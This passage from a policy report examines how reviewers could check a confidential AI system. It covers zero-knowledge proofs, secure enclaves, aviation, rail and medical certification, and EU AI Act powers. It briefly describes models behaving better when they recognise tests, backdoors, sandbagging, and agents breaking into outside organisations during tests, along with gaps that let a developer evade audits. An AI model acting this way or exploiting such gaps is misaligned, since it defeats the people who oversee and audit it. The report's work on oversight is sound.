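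Tern has a more awkward problem with step 5, because the checker needs to know F, and F includes the architecture. An early system, ZkAudit, has this limit. It keeps the weights and training data secret but not the architecture, according to *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024).

Later schemes vary in what they reveal. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for each layer, so a checker can count the layers. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the proof stays the same size however deep the model is, so its size doesn't reveal the depth, but this doesn't by itself hide the architecture from the checker. In principle, Tern could keep F secret and prove only that it makes one pass through at most 100 layers. ZkAudit doesn't attempt this, and Anthropic promises secrecy only for the weights of its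 own system.

### What the proofs cost

Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs were far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best systems as thousands of times slower than running the model. One of these, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

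That paper proposes a method that needs less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values, which takes under 6 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network. The checker needs about 12 milliseconds. But the proof has to include the weights on that path, so a checker would learn more of the model as it collected more proofs.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). The figures below come from Pogorelec and from Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

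| Step | Cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100, a high-end AI chip |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| GPU time compared with just running the model | About 72 times, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested |

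According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds, but only by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes.

A developer is unlikely to prove every reply, because that would multiply its computing bill by 72, but it could prove a random sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If a reviewer picked 300 replies at random after Tern had sent them, and Tern could prove all 300, the reviewer could use the 3/n bound to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all the replies came from another model. Tern would have to keep the records needed to prove any reply, and the reviewer would have to count a missing proof as a failure.

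The limit on length is a bigger problem for Tern. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words, including the prompt. A long hidden plan by an AI agent would probably take far more text. A start-up has reported proving a sequence of about 16,000 tokens on a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that outsiders could not re-run the benchmark.

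Whoever checks a proof also has to trust the checking program, since a mistake there could let a false proof through. FlashProve comes with two checking programs, a fast one and a slow reference version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The two agreed on every test proof, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The program that makes the proofs hasn't been formally verified. A mistake in it couldn't make a correct checking program accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights, so that risk falls mainly on the developer.

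Proofs about training are much less advanced. ZkAudit could prove that a model came from a particular training process on a committed dataset. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe how the developer could then answer an auditor's question by privately calculating any agreed function of the data or weights and proving the result. For example, a copyright holder could find out whether the dataset contained a certain picture without seeing it. But the models were image classifiers and recommendation systems. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates costs for language models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up benchmarks of individual operations on made-up numbers, rather than by proving a full training run.

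### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data hidden from everything else on the machine, and ideally from the machine's owner. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make hardware for this. The chip can produce an attestation, a signed report of which program it ran.

1. The chip maker equips each chip with a secret signing key.
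2. When a program loads in the enclave, the hardware calculates its hash.
3. The hardware signs the hash.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they expected.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests this way. The reviewer and the developer agree on a testing program and check the attestation. The developer then sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, the reviewer sends encrypted questions, and only the result comes out. In the zero-knowledge audit, Tern had to run the problems itself, so it could read them. An enclave can keep the problems secret, so Tern can't train its next model to pass the same test.

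| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Can it hide the weights from the reviewer? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it hide the questions from the developer? | Not in the audit above | Yes |
| Extra computing | About 72 to 94 times with FlashProve | Much less, because the chip runs the model directly |
| What the checker has to trust | The cryptography and the checking program | The chip maker, the physical security of the machine and the program inside |

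The need to trust the hardware is a serious weakness, and *Attestable Audits* acknowledges it. According to noze, NVIDIA's declared protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. In an AI audit, the company under review may own the chips and have unlimited, unsupervised access to them. A neutral data centre would reduce this risk, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights off site.

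Some companies already use enclaves to show customers which code handles their prompts, with mixed results. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches that came to light in November 2026. At one provider, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the enclave worked as intended, but attackers exploited a flaw in the program inside it. Volunteer reviewers had flagged part of that flaw in August but missed the rest.

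An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is well made, so someone competent still has to read the code. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software these providers used, done in 2025.

### What Tern could prove

*Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) makes the most direct case for these tools, presenting zero-knowledge proofs as a way to satisfy laws that require AI systems to be auditable while keeping models and data confidential. Such proofs work well for a statement like "this model scored 12 out of 500", but most safety claims are about what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.

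Suppose Tern reruns the 3,000 tasks that test for hidden plans, this time with a proof for every reply. The proofs would rule out substituted replies, which the auditor in Goyal and colleagues' manipulation experiment could not spot from the answers alone. But the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 0.1%, because proofs add no trials. A model that behaved better because it recognised the test would still produce valid proofs, and so would one with an undetectable backdoor.

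The proofs would also cover only the model, not the tools, memory and safeguards around it. Tern could give the model a new memory file or remove a filter without changing the weights, and every proof would still pass.

Proof of identity is still worth having. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) says that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods, and that it would show whether outside evaluators had tested that version or a different one. Developers could also use it to detect tampering with a model in use. If Tern retrained its model, the fingerprint would change, and everyone could see that the old review no longer applied, even if Tern didn't announce the change.

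To prove a claim about the architecture, Tern could tell the reviewer what F is and prove that F produced the replies. If F makes one pass through 100 layers for each token, the proofs would show that those replies didn't need a loop. But Tern would then have disclosed what it wants to keep secret, at least to the reviewer.

Enclaves look like the more practical option. An engineer could read the code in a clean room, confirm that it has no loop, build the program and publish its hash. Tern's servers would then run the program in enclaves and attest to the same hash. The public would never see the architecture, but would have to trust the engineer about the loop and the chip maker about the hash. The scheme works only if building the same code twice gives the same hash, and Huawei's build process couldn't reliably do that in 2018. The attestations cover only the servers that provide them,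 so Tern could run a looped model for its own researchers on other machines.

Tern's premise about training is harder to prove. Tern could commit to its training code and logs as it produced them, so that nobody could rewrite them undetected before a review. A reviewer could then ask for proof that no grader in those logs had received the model's reasoning text. But a commitment can't show that the logs were complete or truthful when Tern made it. Only a proof of the training itself would link the logs to the finished weights, and no one has demonstrated such a proof at the scale of a frontier model.

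Tern could prove that a particular monitoring model had processed a particular set of transcripts and flagged 40 of them. It couldn't prove with the same methods that the set included every conversation, or that the staff member who opened those 40 transcripts understood the model's reasoning.

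## How aviation, rail and medical-device reviewers see confidential designs

A reviewer who could open any file at Tern and question its engineers would need few cryptographic proofs. Reviewers of aircraft software, railway signalling and medical devices have nearly this much access. Manufacturers in these industries hide their designs from competitors and the public, but they can't sell most safety-critical products without letting a reviewer examine how the products work.

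AI-enabled medical devices are often difficult to patent, so Mintz (2025), an American law firm, suggests that trade secrecy may protect them better. Mintz also warns that applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, can put trade secrets at risk unless the company is very careful.

### Aircraft software

A company that wants to put new software on an airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Most applicants follow DO-178C, which grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. The developer of Level A software has to meet 71 objectives and produce evidence for each. One objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

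Most of this evidence stays with the developer. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the applicant submits a few documents and makes everything else available on request, including the requirements, design, source code and test results. A guide from the engineering company eInfochips, *Understanding DO-178C Certification Artifacts and Software Life Cycle Data Items*, lists three documents to submit: a plan, an index of the exact software configuration, and a final summary of the work. The FAA can therefore read the source code without keeping a copy.

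FAA staff can review software at their own desks or visit the developer. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) lists access to the programmers, their tools and the test equipment as an advantage of visiting. The 2011 edition describes four reviews in detail.

| Review | When it took place | What the developer had to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | After the first version of the plans | Plans for development, testing, version control and quality assurance |
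| Development | Typically with at least half of the requirements, design and code complete | Requirements, design description, source code, problem reports |
| Verification | Typically with at least half of the testing data complete | The above, plus compiled code, test procedures and results |
| Final | After the final build | All the evidence, especially the configuration index and final summary |

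The FAA gave the developer at least four weeks' notice of a visit and sent a report within six weeks of it. If the software failed an objective, the reviewers had to explain why in enough detail for somebody to reconstruct their reasoning years later. In 2017 the FAA deleted part of these instructions "to allow flexibility", and the 2018 edition does not specify the number of reviews. Engineers still commonly refer to the four review stages.

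Reviewing in stages lets a certifier object to a plan before the developer spends years carrying it out. AI reviewers usually arrive much later. METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5, which OpenAI had already trained. A reviewer at the planning stage could have asked how OpenAI would keep its graders from seeing a model's reasoning text, and might have prevented the accident that OpenAI later disclosed.

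FAA reviewers rely mainly on sampling. Suppose one requirement is that the software must warn the crew when cabin pressure falls below a certain value. A reviewer can follow it through the whole project:

1. from the requirement for the aircraft system to the requirement for the software;
2. from there to the part of the design that handles it;
3. to the lines of source code that compare the pressure with the limit;
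4. to the compiled code that runs on the aircraft;
5. to the tests of those lines, and their results.

The reviewer can also trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it. If there isn't one, the developer has to explain what the line is for.

The FAA also checks that the software installed on the aircraft is the approved software, a check HCSEC couldn't make for Huawei's equipment. An inspector confirms that the developer took the right files from its controlled library, followed the approved build and loading instructions, and installed the right version. This works because the developer must keep its build process orderly from the start.

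Federal law protects the trade secrets that companies share with the FAA. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses them without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The FAA can also withhold them when someone requests records under the Freedom of Information Act. In return, the applicant must allow the inspections and tests that the FAA needs to determine whether the product complies, and the FAA won't issue a certificate if the applicant refuses.

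### Delegation to the manufacturer's staff

The FAA has the right to see everything, but its employees don't necessarily look at it all. The agency can authorise private engineers, called designees, to make some findings on its behalf. One type is the designated engineering representative. AFuzion's *Aviation Development & Certification Tech Info* explains that some of these representatives are consultants, while company representatives work for a manufacturer and approve its technical data or recommend that the FAA approve it. Larger manufacturers can have a unit of employees who do this work.

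An FAA designee can review the software and sign a form approving the version that will go into official tests. FAA staff may then rely on the form instead of examining the code themselves. How closely they get involved depends on the software's level, its novelty, the manufacturer's experience and the designees available. The FAA can also stay out of the software review entirely, but the applicant must still produce the evidence.

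Delegation keeps the design confidential because the person who reviews it already works for the company that owns it. It also gives the FAA access to specialists it might not be able to hire. The drawback is that the reviewer's employer wants the product approved, a problem that became notorious after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. FAA designees act under a public authority that can inspect their work and take away their authorisation, so aviation is an imperfect precedent for letting an AI developer's own staff check its models without such oversight.

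### European rail

European suppliers of electronic railway signalling write a safety case under the standard EN 50129. The safety case describes the system, explains how the supplier managed quality and safety, and gives the technical reasons for believing the design is safe. The technical part has to explain what happens when components fail, so it can contain much of what a competitor would like to know. An independent safety assessor examines the safety case and the evidence behind it. A supplier can also cite an existing product's safety case instead of repeating its arguments.

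EU law adds an assessment of how the railway managed the risks of a change. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires the "proposer" of a significant change, which may be a train operator, a track owner or a manufacturer, to appoint an independent assessment body at the earliest appropriate stage. The proposer must document its work so that this body can access all the necessary evidence. The assessors study the change, examine the processes for managing safety and quality, and check that staff followed them during design and implementation.

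The proposer usually decides whether its own change is significant, which leaves a gap at the start of the process. It has to consider the worst credible failure, how novel and complex the change is, and whether staff could monitor or reverse it. It also has to consider together any recent changes that it judged insignificant individually. This requirement would be useful for AI, where a developer might release five small updates without a new review and end up with a very different model.

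The proposer decides whether and how to act on the assessors' conclusions, and must document its reasons for any disagreement. It then signs a declaration that all identified hazards are acceptably controlled. Other people may have to rely heavily on the assessors' report. Under the regulation as amended in 2015, a national safety authority can't demand extra checks unless it can show a substantial safety risk, and a later assessor can't reopen the result if the system is reused under the same conditions.

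People who rely on the report need to know what the assessors couldn't see. ERA's *Harmonised template for the AsBo safety assessment report* (2023), from the European Union Agency for Railways, has a place for this. "AsBo" is short for assessment body. Under the template, the assessors report:

- anything outside the scope of their work, including restrictions in their contract;
- whether the proposer hired them early or late in the project;
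- how they chose the areas to examine in depth;
- why they didn't interview staff, if they only read documents;
- any problems that remain open, and whether each one prevents a positive report.

Assessors who issue a positive report despite an open problem have to explain why. If they couldn't get important evidence, they could therefore withhold a positive report, or at least tell readers about the restriction. By contrast, readers of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports sometimes learn only that private correspondence resolved an objection.

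The assessors also have a duty of confidentiality under ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. Their report includes the main problems that the proposer fixed but can leave out the detailed history. Another assessor or an authority may ask for that history, but the first assessor needs the proposer's permission to share it. A second reviewer may therefore find it hard to learn exactly what the first one saw.

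### American train control

American railroads use positive train control, which can stop a train automatically when the driver makes certain dangerous mistakes. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) must certify a required system before a railroad puts it into service. If the FRA decides an independent assessment is necessary, an outside reviewer examines how the supplier designed and tested the system.

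eCFR's *Part 236*, the federal rules for signalling and train control, deals with the reviewer's access in Appendix F. The supplier must provide "any and all documentation that the reviewer requests" and let the reviewer attend any design meeting that the reviewer considers necessary. FRA staff may come along to monitor the assessment. The reviewer checks the supplier's list of hazards and its analyses of how components could fail, and comments on the methods it used to develop the software.

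Reviewers also choose safety-critical software modules at random and check whether the developers followed the relevant standards. They have to check enough modules to be confident about the ones they leave out, but the rules don't specify a number. Random checks are good at exposing widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single mistake. Suppose a system has 1,000 modules and the developers violated the standards on 10 of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those, the reviewer would have to check about 260 modules. If only one module were bad, the reviewer would have to check 950.

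The reviewer can advise the supplier but should not help design the system, partly to protect the supplier's ownership of it. The final report must include each weakness the reviewer found, what each party thinks about it, and any information the reviewer asked for but didn't get. The railroad receives this report before testing the installed system.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) can inspect facilities, design materials and test records, and interview anyone involved with the system. A company can ask the FRA to keep parts of an application confidential, but it must submit both the complete document and a redacted version. The FRA can consider the complete document, while the public sees and comments on the redacted version.

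Withholding safety data from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) works against the applicant. If an applicant doesn't provide data the FRA has requested, the agency may conclude that "potential hazards could or will arise". The railroad can't use a required system without certification, and the FRA can withdraw certification later if it discovers an error or fraud. Breaking the rules can lead to fines, and knowingly filing a false report can lead to criminal penalties.

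Under these rules, missing information can count against the applicant. METR could neither compel OpenAI to answer nor keep a model off the market, so it could only make its conclusions about OpenAI's models conditional on unchecked assumptions. An AI reviewer without legal powers could still follow the American railway rule on reporting by publishing a list of everything it asked for and didn't get.

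### Medical devices in the United States

The riskiest medical devices need premarket approval from the FDA. The manufacturer submits clinical evidence and detailed information about the device and how it is made. AdvaMed (2023), a trade association, describes an initial check within 15 days, a decision on whether to accept the application for full review within 45, and a substantive review within 90. If the FDA finds a major deficiency, it sends a letter and pauses the review period, so a manufacturer that withholds important information delays its own product.

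In its general guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers of higher-risk software to submit the requirements, the architecture, a detailed design specification, test results and a list of known, unfixed bugs. Source code isn't a standard part of the submission, so FDA reviewers often see less of the program than FAA reviewers can. They still often see much more of the design than most outside AI reviewers have.

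Sometimes even the manufacturer doesn't know how part of its device works. For example, a start-up might build a heart monitor around a signal-processing module from a supplier that wants to keep the module's design secret from the start-up. The FDA's *Device Master Files* describes an arrangement for this situation.

1. The supplier sends the FDA a master file containing the confidential information.
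2. The FDA gives the file a number.
3. The supplier writes a letter allowing the FDA to use the file when it reviews the heart monitor.
4. The start-up includes the letter in its own application.
5. The FDA reads both the application and the file, and may inspect the supplier's factory.

The start-up never has to see the file. But an incomplete or inaccurate file may hurt its application, so it has a reason to choose a supplier that cooperates with the FDA. Once the FDA has used the file to approve the device, the supplier can't withdraw its permission. The supplier also has to warn its customers before it changes the module, because the change could leave them selling a device the FDA hasn't approved. The FDA keeps trade secrets in the file confidential but publishes a summary of the safety evidence for devices that go through premarket approval.

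This arrangement would suit AI well because many companies build products on models they can't inspect. If Tern sold its model to a hospital software company, Tern could give a regulator its architecture and training records, and the software company could refer to them without reading them. One file could support hundreds of products. Keeping the file current would be the hard part, because AI developers replace their models every few months, and each customer would need to know whether its approval still covered the new one.

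### Medical devices in Europe

In the European Union, a manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk medical device applies to a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires technical documentation that lets the assessors understand how the manufacturer designed the device. This documentation also covers specifications, manufacturing processes, supplier and subcontractor sites, and the testing of any software. The notified body assesses the documentation for every one of the riskiest devices, but only for a sample of many others.

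The manufacturer must also allow audits at its premises. The regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires an audit at least once a year and an unannounced one at least once every five years. The unannounced audit can include suppliers, and the auditors test samples of the devices or check them against the technical documentation. Regulators began to press for unannounced audits after a French company was found to have filled breast implants with unapproved silicone.

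The notified body and its staff must keep trade secrets confidential. A manufacturer that refuses an audit can lose its certificate, and without one it can't legally sell the device in the EU. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. If it withdraws an application before a decision, the notified body must inform the others, which makes it harder to shop around for a more lenient assessor.

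An unannounced audit would be useful at Tern. An engineer who arrived without warning could check how many passes the model was making that day, compare the program on the servers with the one in the file, and pick a few hundred conversations to see whether staff had read them. Tern would have little time to prepare a special version. The visit would be less useful for testing the model, which behaves the same way whether or not Tern expects an auditor.

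### Why an AI design reveals less

Reviewers in all these fields assume that an expert can learn a lot from seeing a design. That is a fair assumption for ordinary software, because people wrote each part for a purpose. The traceability objection to treating AI like avionics is that nobody writes the weights of a neural network, and no engineer can point to the ones that make a chatbot refuse a request for a nerve agent.

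| What a reviewer wants to know | Aircraft software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Which part carries out this requirement? | The developer can point to the lines of code | Usually nobody knows |
| Does the program contain anything that nobody asked for? | Look for code that leads to no requirement | No single weight leads to a requirement |
| Have the tests exercised every part? | Record which code ran during the tests | Nearly every weight may take part in every answer |
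| What could this change affect? | Follow the connections to other parts of the code | Further training can affect any behaviour |

Aviation's method for checking how thoroughly software has been tested can work badly for neural networks. Aircraft engineers record which parts of the code have run during testing, because code that has never run may contain a fault the tests could not have found. In a dense network, where every layer uses all its weights, a single question can use almost all the weights in the network. The developer could therefore report nearly complete coverage after one test, having learned almost nothing about how the model answers other questions.

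EASA (2026) accepts part of the objection. It wrote in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that engineers may not be able to describe a learning system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game had the model's weights and probes to examine them, but that wasn't enough.

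### What a reviewer can still trace

EASA says a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The reviewer should therefore examine how the developer chose, labelled and protected its data, how it trained the model, and how it tested the result. People make all these decisions and can keep records of them.

For Tern, a reviewer could start with the requirement that training must not reward misleading reasoning, then examine in turn the instructions for the graders, the code that decided what the graders could see, the logs of the training runs, and the tests of the finished model. The reviewer could pick some runs at random, as an American railway assessor picks software modules. Good training records can show what Tern rewarded, but not everything the model learned from the rewards.

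The records can still reveal a lot. METR learned that Anthropic's scan of its training tasks had partly failed, and found the flaw in the company's staff survey, without needing to understand the model's weights.

Aviation and rail reviewers rely partly on records of how a system was developed. The FAA described the previous version of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, as "process-oriented guidance", meaning it largely covers how developers work. For a technical function whose failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the European rail regulation sets a target of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. Ordinary testing cannot show that software meets this target, so the regulation also requires processes strict enough to control faults in the design.

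Aviation has a better reason to trust its processes than AI development does. Engineers understand how a missing requirement or a careless change causes a software fault, and they have decades of flights to learn from. AI developers have only a few years of experience with their current training methods, which they change constantly. Nobody has shown that a particular set of training records makes a model unlikely to pursue a hidden plan, let alone that it reduces the chance to one in a billion.

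The traceability objection therefore matters more for some claims than for others. Tern's statement about its architecture concerns an ordinary program, which an engineer can read. Its statements about graders and staff concern what people did, which an auditor can check through records and interviews. The objection is much more serious for a claim that the model has learned to be honest, because the evidence is in the weights, which nobody can read well enough. The reviewer has to rely on tests, which are limited by small samples and by models that recognise when they are being tested.

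### What regulators now accept

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for machine learning. EASA published its proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety while allowing AI into more areas of aviation. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with people under human supervision. Systems that would operate with little or no human involvement belong to a higher level in EASA's plans.

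The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it learns patterns from unlabelled data. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. A chatbot like Tern's would be outside the proposed framework on both counts, because it generates text and was trained partly by reinforcement learning. EASA published a further draft of its guidance in June 2026, and in September it still described large language models as an emerging technology for discussion.

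The FAA has also moved cautiously. In a 2024 roadmap, it distinguished AI that stops learning before entering service from AI that keeps learning in use, and proposed starting with simpler, lower-risk uses. A model that doesn't change in service is much easier to certify because the reviewer can at least be sure that the version on the aircraft is the one that passed.

The FDA has much more practical experience, having authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them for analysing medical images. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked manufacturers to describe the model, where the training and test data came from, how they kept the two apart, and how well the device worked for different groups of patients. These details would fill some gaps in what the public knew about Epic's sepsis model, such as whether its test patients resembled those in a particular hospital.

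Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates. They describe what they intend to change, how they will test each change, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without applying again. For instance, a manufacturer could retrain scan-reading software on images from a new type of scanner, provided it passed the agreed tests. This is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, but it depends on knowing in advance roughly what an update will do, and AI developers often train a new general-purpose model because they want it to do things the old one couldn't.

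Most of these medical devices do a narrow task and produce a result that doctors can check. A device that looks for broken bones can be wrong in only a few ways, and a reviewer can compare its answers with those of specialists. EASA likewise wants evidence that an AI system works safely within its "declared operational domain", meaning the conditions its maker says it is for. A developer that sells one model to write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the internet would struggle to declare a domain narrow enough for anyone to test.

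## Legal powers to inspect an AI design

Aircraft makers must let regulators read their source code to get a certificate, whereas AI developers have mostly given reviewers access voluntarily. Here, "granted access" means access that a developer chooses to give, and "compelled access" means access that a law can force it to give.

### When a review goes badly

The kind of access a reviewer has matters mainly when the two sides disagree. Suppose Tern's reviewer finds that the model solves problems that seem to need 500 silent steps, and asks for the code that runs it. If Tern granted access under a contract, it can reply that the code is outside the agreed scope, offer a call with an engineer instead, or wait for the contract to run out. Goyal and colleagues report that the outsiders who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not query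 the main model involved.

A reviewer learns little from a developer's refusal to share its code, because an honest developer also has secrets to protect. If Tern would refuse 60% of the time when its model had a loop and 30% of the time when it didn't, a refusal would only double the odds of a loop, raising a 50% probability to 67%. Under a law that doesn't accept trade secrecy as an excuse, the reviewer would either get the code or have a violation to report.

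In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups welcomed the developers' voluntary commitments to transparency but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

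| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | It gets the company's own account |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Demand access to the model itself | Information requests weren't enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk in the EU |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Orders to reduce a systemic risk need serious, substantiated concern from an evaluation |
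| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company can respond first |

The Commission can also fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A developer's assurance to the Commission is therefore more credible than the same assurance to METR, which cannot punish a false one. If Tern had a turnover of €10 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €300 million for a false answer about its layers.

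The European Commission's text of *Article 92* mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for:

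- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it;
- every level of access that the company's own employees have.

The company must not leave in place technical obstacles that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require it to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. That would stop Tern from collecting the test questions.

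In theory, this is enough to settle whether Tern's model loops. To check the premise about training, the Commission could use an information request to demand records of what the graders saw.

The Commission must give notice before using Article 92, whereas a notified body can inspect a medical-device factory unannounced. The Commission's request must state the purpose, the reasons and a deadline, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. Tern would therefore have time to make changes before the Commission examined its system.

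The Commission also needs people who can understand the designs it inspects. Hatheway (2026) writes in an opinion article, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or any other AI provider during at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so under such contracts.

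Even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation.

### Outside evaluators and notified bodies

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or they can show it in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Those who sign the Code's safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks.

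A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception may matter a lot while so few organisations can do the work.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of the access external evaluators should get, including activations, logits, the chain of thought and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator given only a chat window can't enforce the EU's Code of Practice itself, but it can complain to the AI Office, which would have to decide whether the developer had broken the AI Act. In practice, evaluators still depend on developers to grant this access, though the AI Office could intervene.

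The AI Office is working on the terms for external evaluators. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* described the Office's plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In November, the Office asked in the Commission's *Call for participants* how much access evaluators who work inside a developer should have, and on what grounds the developer might delay or redact their findings. It will hold a workshop on those questions in January 2027.

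The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used for listed purposes such as identifying people from their faces or screening job applicants. Most developers of these systems can assess the systems themselves, but some must go to a notified body. Annex VII sets out what the notified body can see.

1. It examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as it needs this for its work.
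3. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own.
4. If it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking and they have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including the relevant parameters.

A notified body would therefore often examine the data long before it saw any weights. That order suits a hiring tool, where skewed data is an obvious source of unfairness, but it would suit Tern less well because Tern's claim depends on the architecture. Notified bodies have also had little practice using this right, since the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules in 2026.

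Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, notified bodies and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations.

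According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the clearest example so far of a regulator moving from voluntary to compelled access in frontier AI. A private reviewer who found the same documents inadequate could have asked for more, but could not have compelled the companies to provide it.

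Bloomberg reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. As of 6 December it had not opened them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So it had not publicly used its power to inspect either company's models.

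The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

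The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase seems to describe a planned trial, so it may not apply to the Hugging Face breach, which nobody planned, even though the breach affected a real company. The Commission probably has a better argument if the developer had already released the model, or released it later, because the duty to assess its risks would then clearly apply. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act, although a cautious company might do that without accepting that it had to.

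If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are correct, the Commission might have no right to see a dangerous model until the developer released it, even if the developer's staff used it widely.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires much more disclosure than inspection. It applies mainly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved.

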